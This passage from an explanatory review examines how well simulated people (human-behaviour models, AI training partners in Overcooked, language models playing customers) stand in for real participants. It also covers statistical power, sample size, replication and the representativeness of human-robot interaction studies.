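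The aspects of human behavior that matter also depend on the robot, as the hostile driver example shows. A car that planned five steps ahead benefited from a wrong prediction that might have hurt a car planning fifty steps ahead. An engineer who improves the planner may therefore need a more accurate model of people, even if the people and the task stay the same.

### Cooking with simulated and real partners

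A direct way to check whether a simulated person is good enough is to repeat the experiment with real people. Researchers have done this most often with *Overcooked*, a video game in which two cooks share a small kitchen. The AI partner controls a cook on the screen, so these studies test how well players time their actions and stay out of each other's way, but they don't involve a physical robot.

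Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, created a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two players share points for putting three onions in a pot, waiting for the soup to cook, pouring it into a dish and serving it. The researchers recorded about 16 games between two people in each of five kitchens, randomly split the games into two halves, and trained a model on each half to imitate human moves. One model was a training partner for an AI, and the other, the proxy, stood in for a person in the tests. This is less circular than testing the AI with the same model it trained with, though both halves came from the same group of players.

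The AI trained with the human model worked much better with the proxy than AIs trained only with copies of themselves or with other AIs. Those AIs had learned rigid habits. In one kitchen, one of them used only the top pot and waited there while its partner filled the bottom one.

The researchers then recruited 60 people online, each of whom played with one type of AI in all five kitchens. The AI trained with the human model scored higher than the other two types in three kitchens and about the same as the better of those types in the remaining two. Its advantage was smaller than when the AIs were tested with the proxy. Carroll and colleagues think this is because people adapt. An AI trained with itself kept carrying soup along a particular path even when someone was standing there, and people learned to step aside. The proxy didn't learn, so testing with it understated how well the rigid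 AIs worked with people.

The statistical evidence is also weaker than it appears. The researchers removed 41 games, and in many of them people seemed to be testing the AI's limits instead of cooking. With those games included, the advantage over the AI trained with itself was no longer significant (p = 0.06). The main test has 224 degrees of freedom, so it evidently treats each game, rather than each of the 60 players, as an independent observation.

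Unlike most studies of task performance, this one also tested predictions directly. The imitation models predicted what people did in the new games much better than the self-trained AIs did. But this accuracy might have had little to do with the higher scores. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that a clumsy, unpredictable training partner could raise scores simply by exposing an AI to more situations, whether or not it resembles a human, though they thought this explanation unlikely.

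Later work makes it look much more likely. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) trained an AI with 32 other AIs, none of which had learned from people. They saved each partner at three stages of its training, so the partners ranged from unskilled to expert. The resulting AI outscored one trained with a human model when playing with both a proxy and 114 participants, who also preferred it. When the researchers used only fully trained partners instead of this mix of skill levels, soup deliveries with the proxy fell from 10.6 to 4.7 per game. Their human model was built from five recorded games per kitchen, about a third as many as in the 2019 study, so a better model might have narrowed the gap between the two AIs.

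Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) concluded in *OvercookedV2* that AIs fail with new partners in *Overcooked* mostly because they encounter situations they never saw in training. The researchers consider the original game unsuitable for testing coordination. If they are right, a high score with a person shows that an AI has trained on a wide range of situations, not that it understands its partner.

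A simulated population can also vary in skill without varying in intent. Every partner in the 2021 training pool had the same goal, to score as many points as possible. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a player who dislikes onions and cooks only with tomatoes. An AI trained by the 2021 method still added onions to the tomatoes, which made the soup worthless. A robot in a real kitchen would often encounter such preferences, and tests with a simulated population that lacks them would not reveal this failure.

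Researchers still test with people. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) includes a study with 25 users because people adapt to their partners in ways that are hard to simulate. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), 40 participants generally scored lower when paired with the AIs than other AIs did. The researchers attribute this to differences in how well people knew the game.

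The largest recent comparison is more encouraging for simulation. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained an AI with many partners in many computer-generated kitchens, much as Carroll and colleagues had suggested. The AI scored highest with a human proxy in the five standard kitchens and with 73 real people in two of them, although it had never trained there and most of its rivals had. The proxy tests therefore correctly identified the best AI. Predicting the size of its lead is harder, and the prediction from proxy tests in 2019 was wrong.

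### Language models as stand-in users

A newer way to simulate a person is to instruct a language model to play a user. The model can talk and needs no hand-written reward function, so it is attractive for testing assistants. Two studies from 2026 compared these simulated users with people on τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks such as returning an order or changing a flight. Both studies tested software assistants that people type to, not robots.

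In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 language models play the customer in the same 165 tasks, with the same assistant. The assistant succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers, who were easier to deal with. For example, 49% of GPT-4o's messages were polite and 1% were short, compared with 15% and 29% of people's messages. Simulated customers also tended to give all the details at once and rarely complained when the assistant made a mistake.

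Four models trained specifically to imitate users or human behaviour erred in the other direction, with success rates below the human figure. The researchers think these models were bad at following the task instructions, not more realistic. Telling a general-purpose model to act more like the people in the study made some of its habits more human, but lowered its overall similarity score on 50 tasks from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated users for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds.

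An average can hide large errors in both directions. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) used 18 tasks at six levels of difficulty, from those in which the assistant never succeeded with simulated users to those in which it always did. The assistant's average success rate was 50% with simulated users, by design, and 45.2% with participants in the United States. But at the hardest level, where it never succeeded with simulated users, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. At the level where it succeeded 60% of the time with simulated users, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people. The average gap per level was 15.1 percentage points.

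Part of that gap would have appeared even with perfect simulated users. The researchers sorted the tasks by the results of only five runs each, and a task with a true success rate of 20% fails all five about a third of the time. Some of the "impossible" tasks were therefore probably only difficult. Such sorting errors can't easily explain the gap at the 60% level. The gap also varied between groups of about 40 people, defined by age and by dialect or country. It averaged 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English, so the same simulated user can represent some people much better than others.

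Zheng and colleagues' simulated cooks come closer to a robot's situation. They chop, fry and carry things around a virtual kitchen while an AI assistant watches and gives advice. To check the simulation, the researchers had 45 people control the cook, each with three different assistants. The automatic quality score matched people's preferences in 78.5% of comparisons between two assistants, compared with 50% for guessing.

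The simulated cooks resembled people in some ways but not others. On a similarity scale with a maximum of 1, they scored 0.98 for how requests for guidance varied with a user's tolerance for interruptions, but 0.05 for how often they spoke. They talked to the assistant much more than people did, perhaps because the program kept prompting them to decide whether to speak. Their deliberate mistakes were also unrealistic. People don't know when they have forgotten a step, but the program informed the simulated cook of the mistake and explained that it was a test of the assistant.

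The participants were also at a screen, so the study can't show how well the simulated cooks match how people move in a real kitchen. The difference in talkativeness alone could be serious for a robot that learns what people want partly from what they tell it, because the robot would learn much more from a simulated cook than from a real one who works in silence.

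## How much small samples can show, and whom they represent

Studies with real people are usually much smaller than those with simulated ones, and most of the in-person studies described so far had between 10 and 45 participants. That can be enough to show that a model is badly wrong, but rarely enough to show that it is right. The participants may also differ from the people who will eventually live or work with the robot.

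### What ten people can detect

Suppose a robot with a new model of intent saves people an average of 2 seconds compared with the old robot, and the saving varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 4 seconds. This effect is 0.5 standard deviations, which researchers conventionally call medium. If ten people each work with both robots, the average saving has a standard error of 4/√10, or 1.26 seconds. To be significant at the usual 0.05 level, the measured saving must be at least 2.26 times its standard error. The true saving is only 1.58 times the standard error, so the study will usually not find a significant saving.

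The study has a 29% chance of detecting an effect of this size if the effect exists. This probability is called statistical power, and researchers usually aim for 80%. The table shows the power to detect a medium effect with different numbers of participants.

| Number of people | Everyone tries both robots | Two groups of this size, one robot each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29% | 19% |
| 20 | 56% | 34% |
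| 34 | 81% | 53% |
| 64 | 98% | 80% |

A paired comparison therefore needs about 34 people, while separate groups need 64 each, or 128 in total. *MOFU* (2025), which tested how alive a fluffy robot's movements look, also calculated 64 per group using standard software.

A paired design needs fewer participants when people's times with one robot correlate more strongly with their times with the other. The two columns describe the same pair of robots only if that correlation is 0.5, which *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) also assumed when planning for 30 participants. The paired comparison would need about 15 people with a correlation of 0.8, and about 65 with no correlation.

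Small samples are adequate for large effects. *Understanding User Preferences of a Slope-Aware Variable-Admittance Filter* (2026), a study of a robot guide dog, recruited 15 people after calculating that it needed 12, but the calculation assumed a large effect. In a simple paired comparison, 15 people give 80% power only for effects of about 0.78 standard deviations or more.

Other teams choose their number of participants for different reasons. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026), a study of robot failures, recruited 54 people to cover every combination of failure sequence and trust-repair strategy. In one condition, this left six people for each type of failure. A comparison between two groups of six has about a 12% chance of detecting a medium effect.

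A statistically significant result can still be very imprecise. In the cup-tower experiment by Kwon and colleagues, the risk-aware robot probably saved time, but the 95% interval for the saving runs from 22% to 178% of the measured value.

### Why significant results come out too large

In the example with the 2-second saving, a study of ten people will typically reach significance only if it measures a saving of about 2.9 seconds or more. The studies that reach significance are therefore mostly those in which chance has inflated the saving, and they will report a saving of about 3.3 seconds on average.

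The exaggeration is worse when the effect is measured in standard deviations, because samples in which people happen to vary less than usual are also more likely to reach significance. The average significant result will be about 1.0 standard deviations, twice the true effect. Another team using this result to plan a follow-up will calculate that ten people give 80% power, when the true power is 29%.

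Low power also makes a significant result less trustworthy. Suppose researchers test 100 ideas, of which 20 have a medium effect and 80 have none. Each study of an idea with no effect has a 5% chance of a false alarm, whatever its sample size, so the researchers will get about 4 false alarms. With ten people per study, they will also detect about 6 of the real effects, so 40% of their significant results will be false. With 34 people per study, they will detect about 16, which lowers the share to 20%.

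### Why a match is harder to confirm than a mismatch

Suppose a model predicts that 50% of people will pass an obstacle on the left, and researchers decide beforehand that a true rate within 10 points of this counts as a match. They can use an equivalence test made up of two one-sided tests. One has to rule out a true rate of 40% or less, and the other a true rate of 60% or more, each at the 5% level. If the prediction is exactly right, the number of people needed for 80% power is:

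n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.10² ≈ 214

The 1.645 is the cut-off for a one-sided test at 5%. The 1.282 comes from dividing the 20% chance of failure equally between the two tests.

With fewer than about 68 people, the study can't pass this test even if exactly half of them go left, because the result is too imprecise to rule out both 40% and 60%. Confirming a model that is slightly wrong takes a much larger sample. If the true rate is 55%, which is still within the margin, a study of 214 people has only about a 42% chance of confirming the match. Reaching 80% power would take more than 600 people. When the prediction itself comes from a control group, as in the path-choice study by Bobu and colleagues, each group needs about 428 people.

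A small study can detect a large mismatch between a model's predictions and people's behavior. If 85% of people go left when the model predicts 50%, a study of 15 people has an 82% chance of a statistically significant result. Small mismatches are about as hard to detect as matches are to confirm. Reliably detecting a 10-point error takes nearly 200 people, and a study of 15 will miss it about 91% of the time.

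A larger study that finds no clear difference is more informative. *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (2026) compared ways of making language models better at inferring what people think. The researchers calculated that they needed 37 people in one group and 30 in the other to detect weak agreement about which method was best, and recruited 50 for each. They found no strong, consistent preference and concluded that any differences are probably subtle, which is reasonable and more cautious than saying there are none.

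### More trials are not more people

When researchers estimate an average across people from repeated trials, they can calculate how many independent observations their data are worth:

effective sample size = people × trials per person / (1 + (trials per person − 1) × ρ)

Here, ρ is the share of the variation that comes from stable differences between people. If ρ is 0.5 and ten people each do 20 trials, the 200 trials give about as much information as 19 independent ones. More trials from the same ten people could never raise that number above 20.

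When everyone works with both robots, stable habits cancel out of the comparison. But people can still differ in how much the new robot helps them, and researchers can allow for this with a mixed-effects model:

time = average time + person's own difference − (average saving + person's own extra saving) × robot + noise

"Robot" is 1 for the new robot and 0 for the old one. The model treats the two personal terms as random draws from bell curves and estimates their widths. Being slow with both robots affects a person's first term, and gaining unusually little from the new robot affects the second.

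If personal savings have a standard deviation of τ and single trials vary with a standard deviation of σ, then for N people doing m trials with each robot:

standard error of the average saving = √(τ²/N + 2σ²/(N × m))

Suppose τ is 2 seconds and σ is 4 seconds. If ten people do 50 trials with each robot, the standard error is 0.68 seconds. If 100 people do five trials with each, the total is still 1,000 trials, but the standard error falls to 0.32 seconds. More trials per person reduce only the second term under the square root.

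A mixed-effects model doesn't solve the problem if researchers leave out the term that lets savings vary from person to person. With ten people and 50 trials per robot, the software would report a standard error of about 0.26 instead of 0.68, which could make a chance difference look like strong evidence. Several studies described earlier may have a similar error, because their analyses have far more degrees of freedom than participants. Including the term doesn't fully compensate for a small sample, because ten people give only a rough estimate of how much savings vary between people.

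*Grounding and Communication Effort in Human-Robot Collaboration* used mixed-effects models designed for ordered ratings. The required sample was 27 participants by a standard calculation and 28 by simulation. The standard calculation assumed a one-tailed test, which can detect an effect in only one direction. In a simple paired comparison, such a test requires about a fifth fewer participants than a two-tailed test. The researchers also interviewed all 32 participants and described the study as exploratory.

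### What reviews and replications have found

Psychologists became more concerned about small samples after a large project reproduced only 39 of 100 published effects. *Crisis Ahead?* (Leichtmann et al., 2022) asks whether user studies with robots have similar problems and examines nine meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies.

The median sample was 21 people in studies of robots that look eerily human, 22 in studies of robot design at work, 29 in studies of children's trust and 37 in studies of personal space. About three-quarters of studies of robot-assisted cognitive training had fewer than 20 people. For comparison, *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* cites a 2016 survey that found a median sample of 20 people in studies at a leading conference on human-computer interaction.

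Whether such numbers are enough depends on the design. With 37 people, a paired comparison has 84% power to detect a medium effect, but a comparison of two groups of 18 or 19 has only about 30%. Effects may also be smaller than medium. Leichtmann and colleagues found that most effects in the meta-analyses were small to moderate, and the average in social psychology is a correlation of 0.21. For two equal groups, that correlation corresponds to a difference of about 0.43 standard deviations, and detecting it takes roughly 86 people per group.

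Most of these studies were about attitudes, trust and personality. A robot that reaches for the cup someone wants may have a larger effect than a robot with a different personality, so the figures don't show that tests of intent models have equally low power.

Researchers rarely report whether they considered statistical power. *Have I Got the Power?* (Bartlett, Edmunds and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 68 papers from two robotics conferences in 2019 and 2020 that included experiments on people. Only five reported power, and only three of those had calculated it before the study. One of the three studies had 49 participants, but its paper gave the required number only as "<250". The other two of the five papers calculated power afterwards. Power calculated afterwards from the measured effect adds no information to the p-value, because the p-value determines it. For example, a result exactly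 at the 0.05 threshold always gives a power of about 50%.

Bartlett and colleagues also write that studies with low power are more likely to reach significance. When an effect is real, such studies are less likely to reach significance, although the significant results they do produce tend to exaggerate the effect.

The few replications that Leichtmann and colleagues found were mostly discouraging:

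- Ullman's team doubted one of its own studies, which had 42 participants. It repeated the study with 200 people and the same robot, with 140 people and a different robot, and with 396 people online. All three attempts failed to reproduce most of the original results, and the team concluded that its main finding had been a false alarm.
- Leichtmann and Nitsch tested 107 people to see whether a known effect of computers on how people answer questions also occurs with a humanoid robot. They did not find it.
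- Wijnen's team replaced a physical robot with one in virtual reality and did not get the original result. With only 38 people, it might have missed a real effect.
- Strait's team ran the same experiment in Germany, the United States and Mexico, with 47, 51 and 72 people. An effect known from psychology appeared again, but lost data at two sites prevented a full test of a second hypothesis about how people perceive the robot.

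Ullman's result is the most informative because the attempt with the same robot had almost five times as many participants. But four projects are too few to estimate how often findings in this field replicate, and none of them tested a model of intent.

Some more recent replications have succeeded. *Tools and methods to study and replicate experiments addressing human social cognition* reports that two experiments, one on gaze following and one on shared experience, gave similar results across laboratories and cultures. RankDBLP's listing of the 2026 Human-Robot Interaction conference includes an out-of-lab replication of a study on a robot's expressive eyes.

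Independent replications are still uncommon. Doane, Munoz Gomez Andrade and colleagues (2025), in *The Prevalence of Replication Studies in Human Factors (2020-2024)*, examined 550 studies in *Human Factors*, a journal about how people use machines of all kinds, and found that about 9% were attempts to replicate earlier work. About three-quarters of those shared an author with the original study. Moussaoui, Marra-Dotts and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Size Justifications and Open Science Practices in Human Factors (2020–2024)*, found that most articles in the same journal did not mention any transparency practices, such as explaining the choice of sample size.

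The Many Robots project aims to repeat important experiments at several sites with real robots. According to the IEEE RO-MAN workshop page *Best Practices for Enabling Reproducible & Replicable Studies in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025), the organizers were still deciding how to choose the experiments.

Better reporting would help with replications and meta-analyses. *Towards Improved Replicability of Human Studies in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bagchi, Holthaus and colleagues, 2023) mentions a meta-analysis that identified 121 relevant studies but could use only 26. The paper proposes a standard form on which researchers would justify their sample size, describe how they recruited people and state whom the results are meant to apply to. Researchers would also report how long each trial lasted, how often people repeated it and how many people were excluded. Holthaus, Rossi and colleagues had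 turned the form into a web page by 2025, as they report in *Would Human-Robot Interaction Conferences Benefit From More Formal Reporting?* The form would make a small study's weaknesses easier to see, though it can't make the study more precise.

### Whether every study needs 64 people per condition

Hoffman and Zhao's primer recommends controlled experiments with enough people to detect the expected effect, and its worked example needs 64 people per condition. In a reply titled *Effect confirmed, patient dead*, Fischer (2020) objects that this almost rules out studies in real settings. Many workplaces have fewer than 64 employees, school classes usually have 20 to 30 children, and units in care homes are small too.

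Fischer also argues that people and robots adapt to each other in ways that researchers often can't predict. Fischer compares a controlled experiment to finding a protein that blocks a virus in a dish, which is useful but doesn't show that a treatment will work in a patient. Many laboratory results would probably not carry over to other people or tasks, so Fischer would not make replication the field's priority.

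The figure of 64 applies only to separate groups and a medium effect. If 25 children in a class each work with both robots, the study has about 67% power for a medium effect and about 97% for a large one (0.8 standard deviations). *Lessons Learned About Designing and Conducting Studies From HRI Experts* describes the primer as a guide to experiments that test hypotheses, so it need not be a standard for every kind of research. Bartlett and colleagues also accept smaller samples with less than 80% power when participants are hard to recruit, as long as researchers report the power and word their conclusions accordingly.

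Fischer is right that a well-powered laboratory study can't show what will happen in a care home. The argument against prioritizing replication is weaker, because researchers gain nothing by studying how an effect that doesn't exist varies between settings. When Ullman's team used the same robot with more people, the effect disappeared, most likely because it had never been real.

Small studies are useful for revealing behaviour that nobody thought to model. Dragan and colleagues needed only five participants and no significance test to see that their cost function left out some of what people expected of the HERB robot's reach.

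A small study is much better at finding a problem than at ruling one out. The chance of seeing a problem at least once is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the share of people who have it and n is the number of participants. If a robot confuses 20% of people, a study of ten has an 89% chance of including at least one of them. If it confuses 5%, the chance is only 40%. If none of the ten is confused, the true share could still be as high as 26% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval).

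### Who takes part

Recruiting more people reduces random error, but not the error from recruiting an unrepresentative group. Suppose 70% of students would let a robot pass first, compared with 50% of the general public. A study of 1,000 students would find about 70%, give or take 3 points, which is about 20 points too high for the public.

University samples are common. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, participants were 18 to 39 years old and were mostly students or university staff. None had worked with robots before, but most participants in the cup-tower experiment had already used the robot. Experienced users may anticipate a robot's movements, while newcomers may hesitate or watch it more closely, so a model could fit one group better than the other. Knowing about the research can also affect how people move, as it may have in the pilot for Kebüde and colleagues' bottle-reaching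 study.

Alan Dix explains in *gaining power (1)* that an effect is easier to detect among very similar users, because individual differences obscure it less, but the result may not apply to anyone else. Leichtmann and colleagues note that robot studies often rely on students or on people from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic countries. Fischer adds that people who volunteer for such studies tend to be interested in new technology. They also know they are safe and have no other work to do during the study, unlike a nurse who meets a robot halfway through a shift.

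Sometimes the participants stand in for the intended users. The 15 participants in the guide-dog study wore blindfolds and were presumably sighted. Their ratings can show whether the handle felt safe or pulled too hard, but someone who has walked with a cane or a dog for years may interpret the same pull differently.

Online recruitment reaches a wider range of people but changes what they can do. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026), participants bet on whether a robot would succeed. Because their pay depended on these bets, the researchers note, they may have been guessing what the experiment would count as success. They also couldn't intervene, whereas someone in the room who saw the robot pick up a stapler instead of a water bottle might stop it before it could correct itself. According to the researchers, some earlier comparisons found that online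 and in-person studies differ only in the size of their effects, while others found that people respond in different ways. An online result therefore can't be converted into an in-person one with a standard correction.

### What changes after the first session

Most of the experiments described so far lasted a single session, so they measured how people respond to a robot they have just met, not how they would respond after a month with it.

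Sagheb and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, found that the general approach behind Sadigh's self-driving car becomes less effective when the same person meets the robot repeatedly, because people learn to anticipate what it will do. Robots programmed to be harder to anticipate kept more of their influence, but being hard to anticipate works against legible motion.

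A robot's influence on a person can fade without any change in what the person wants. In a hypothetical example, an automated car edges into a driver's lane. The driver loses 1 point by yielding, or 4 points by refusing if the car cuts in. At first, the driver thinks there is a 60% chance that the car will cut in, so refusing has an expected loss of 2.4 points. With β = 1, the noisily rational model predicts that the driver will yield 80% of the time.

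Suppose the car always backs off, and the driver gives the initial 60% estimate as much weight as five real encounters. After five encounters, the driver's estimate falls to 30%, and the predicted chance of yielding falls to 55%. After 15 encounters, the estimate is 15% and the chance of yielding is 40%. The driver's reward function and β have not changed, but the car has lost half its influence. A study that covered only the first encounter would have measured an 80% chance of yielding.

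Influence does not necessarily weaken. People may also learn to trust a useful robot, or to work around a rigid one as the *Overcooked* players did.

Long-term findings can also recur in a different group of people. In *Building Long-Term Human–Robot Relationships*, Laban, Kappas and colleagues (2023) studied how people's disclosures to a robot, their perception of it and their well-being changed over time. In 2025, a team that included Laban reported similar findings with people who care for relatives or friends. This supports the original result, but other teams have yet to test it.

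The wider public may change as well. Leichtmann and colleagues suggest that findings from people who know robots only from science fiction may not hold once robots are common at work and at home. A replication ten years later could then fail because people have changed, even if the original result was correct.

### When an average fits nobody

Suppose a model predicts that people will choose the left path 73% of the time, and participants in a study do so on average. Half of them might go left 96% of the time and the other half 50% of the time, in which case nobody behaves as the model predicts. A robot that relied on the model would be too confident that half of its users would go left, and not confident enough about the other half.

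No sample size can reveal this problem if each person chooses only once, but with 20 choices per person, the two explanations predict different spreads in how often people go left. If everyone has a 73% chance of going left, most people will go left between 11 and 18 times, and the counts will have a standard deviation of 2.0. In the mixed group, the counts will cluster around 10 and 19, with a standard deviation of 4.9. Ten people are usually enough to detect a difference this large, so repeated trials can be more useful than extra participants for testing how well a model fits individuals.

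Averages can mislead about learning in the same way. Ten drivers might each yield to an automated car every time until they lose patience, and then never yield again. If one more driver stops yielding after each encounter, the average rate of yielding falls by 10 percentage points each time. A model of gradual learning would fit that average well, even though every driver changed suddenly.

Fitting a separate model to each person avoids this problem but requires a lot of data. If a person chooses an option about half the time, researchers need about 96 of that person's choices to estimate the rate to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence. By the end, the person may choose differently than at the start because they are tired or have learned what the robot will do.
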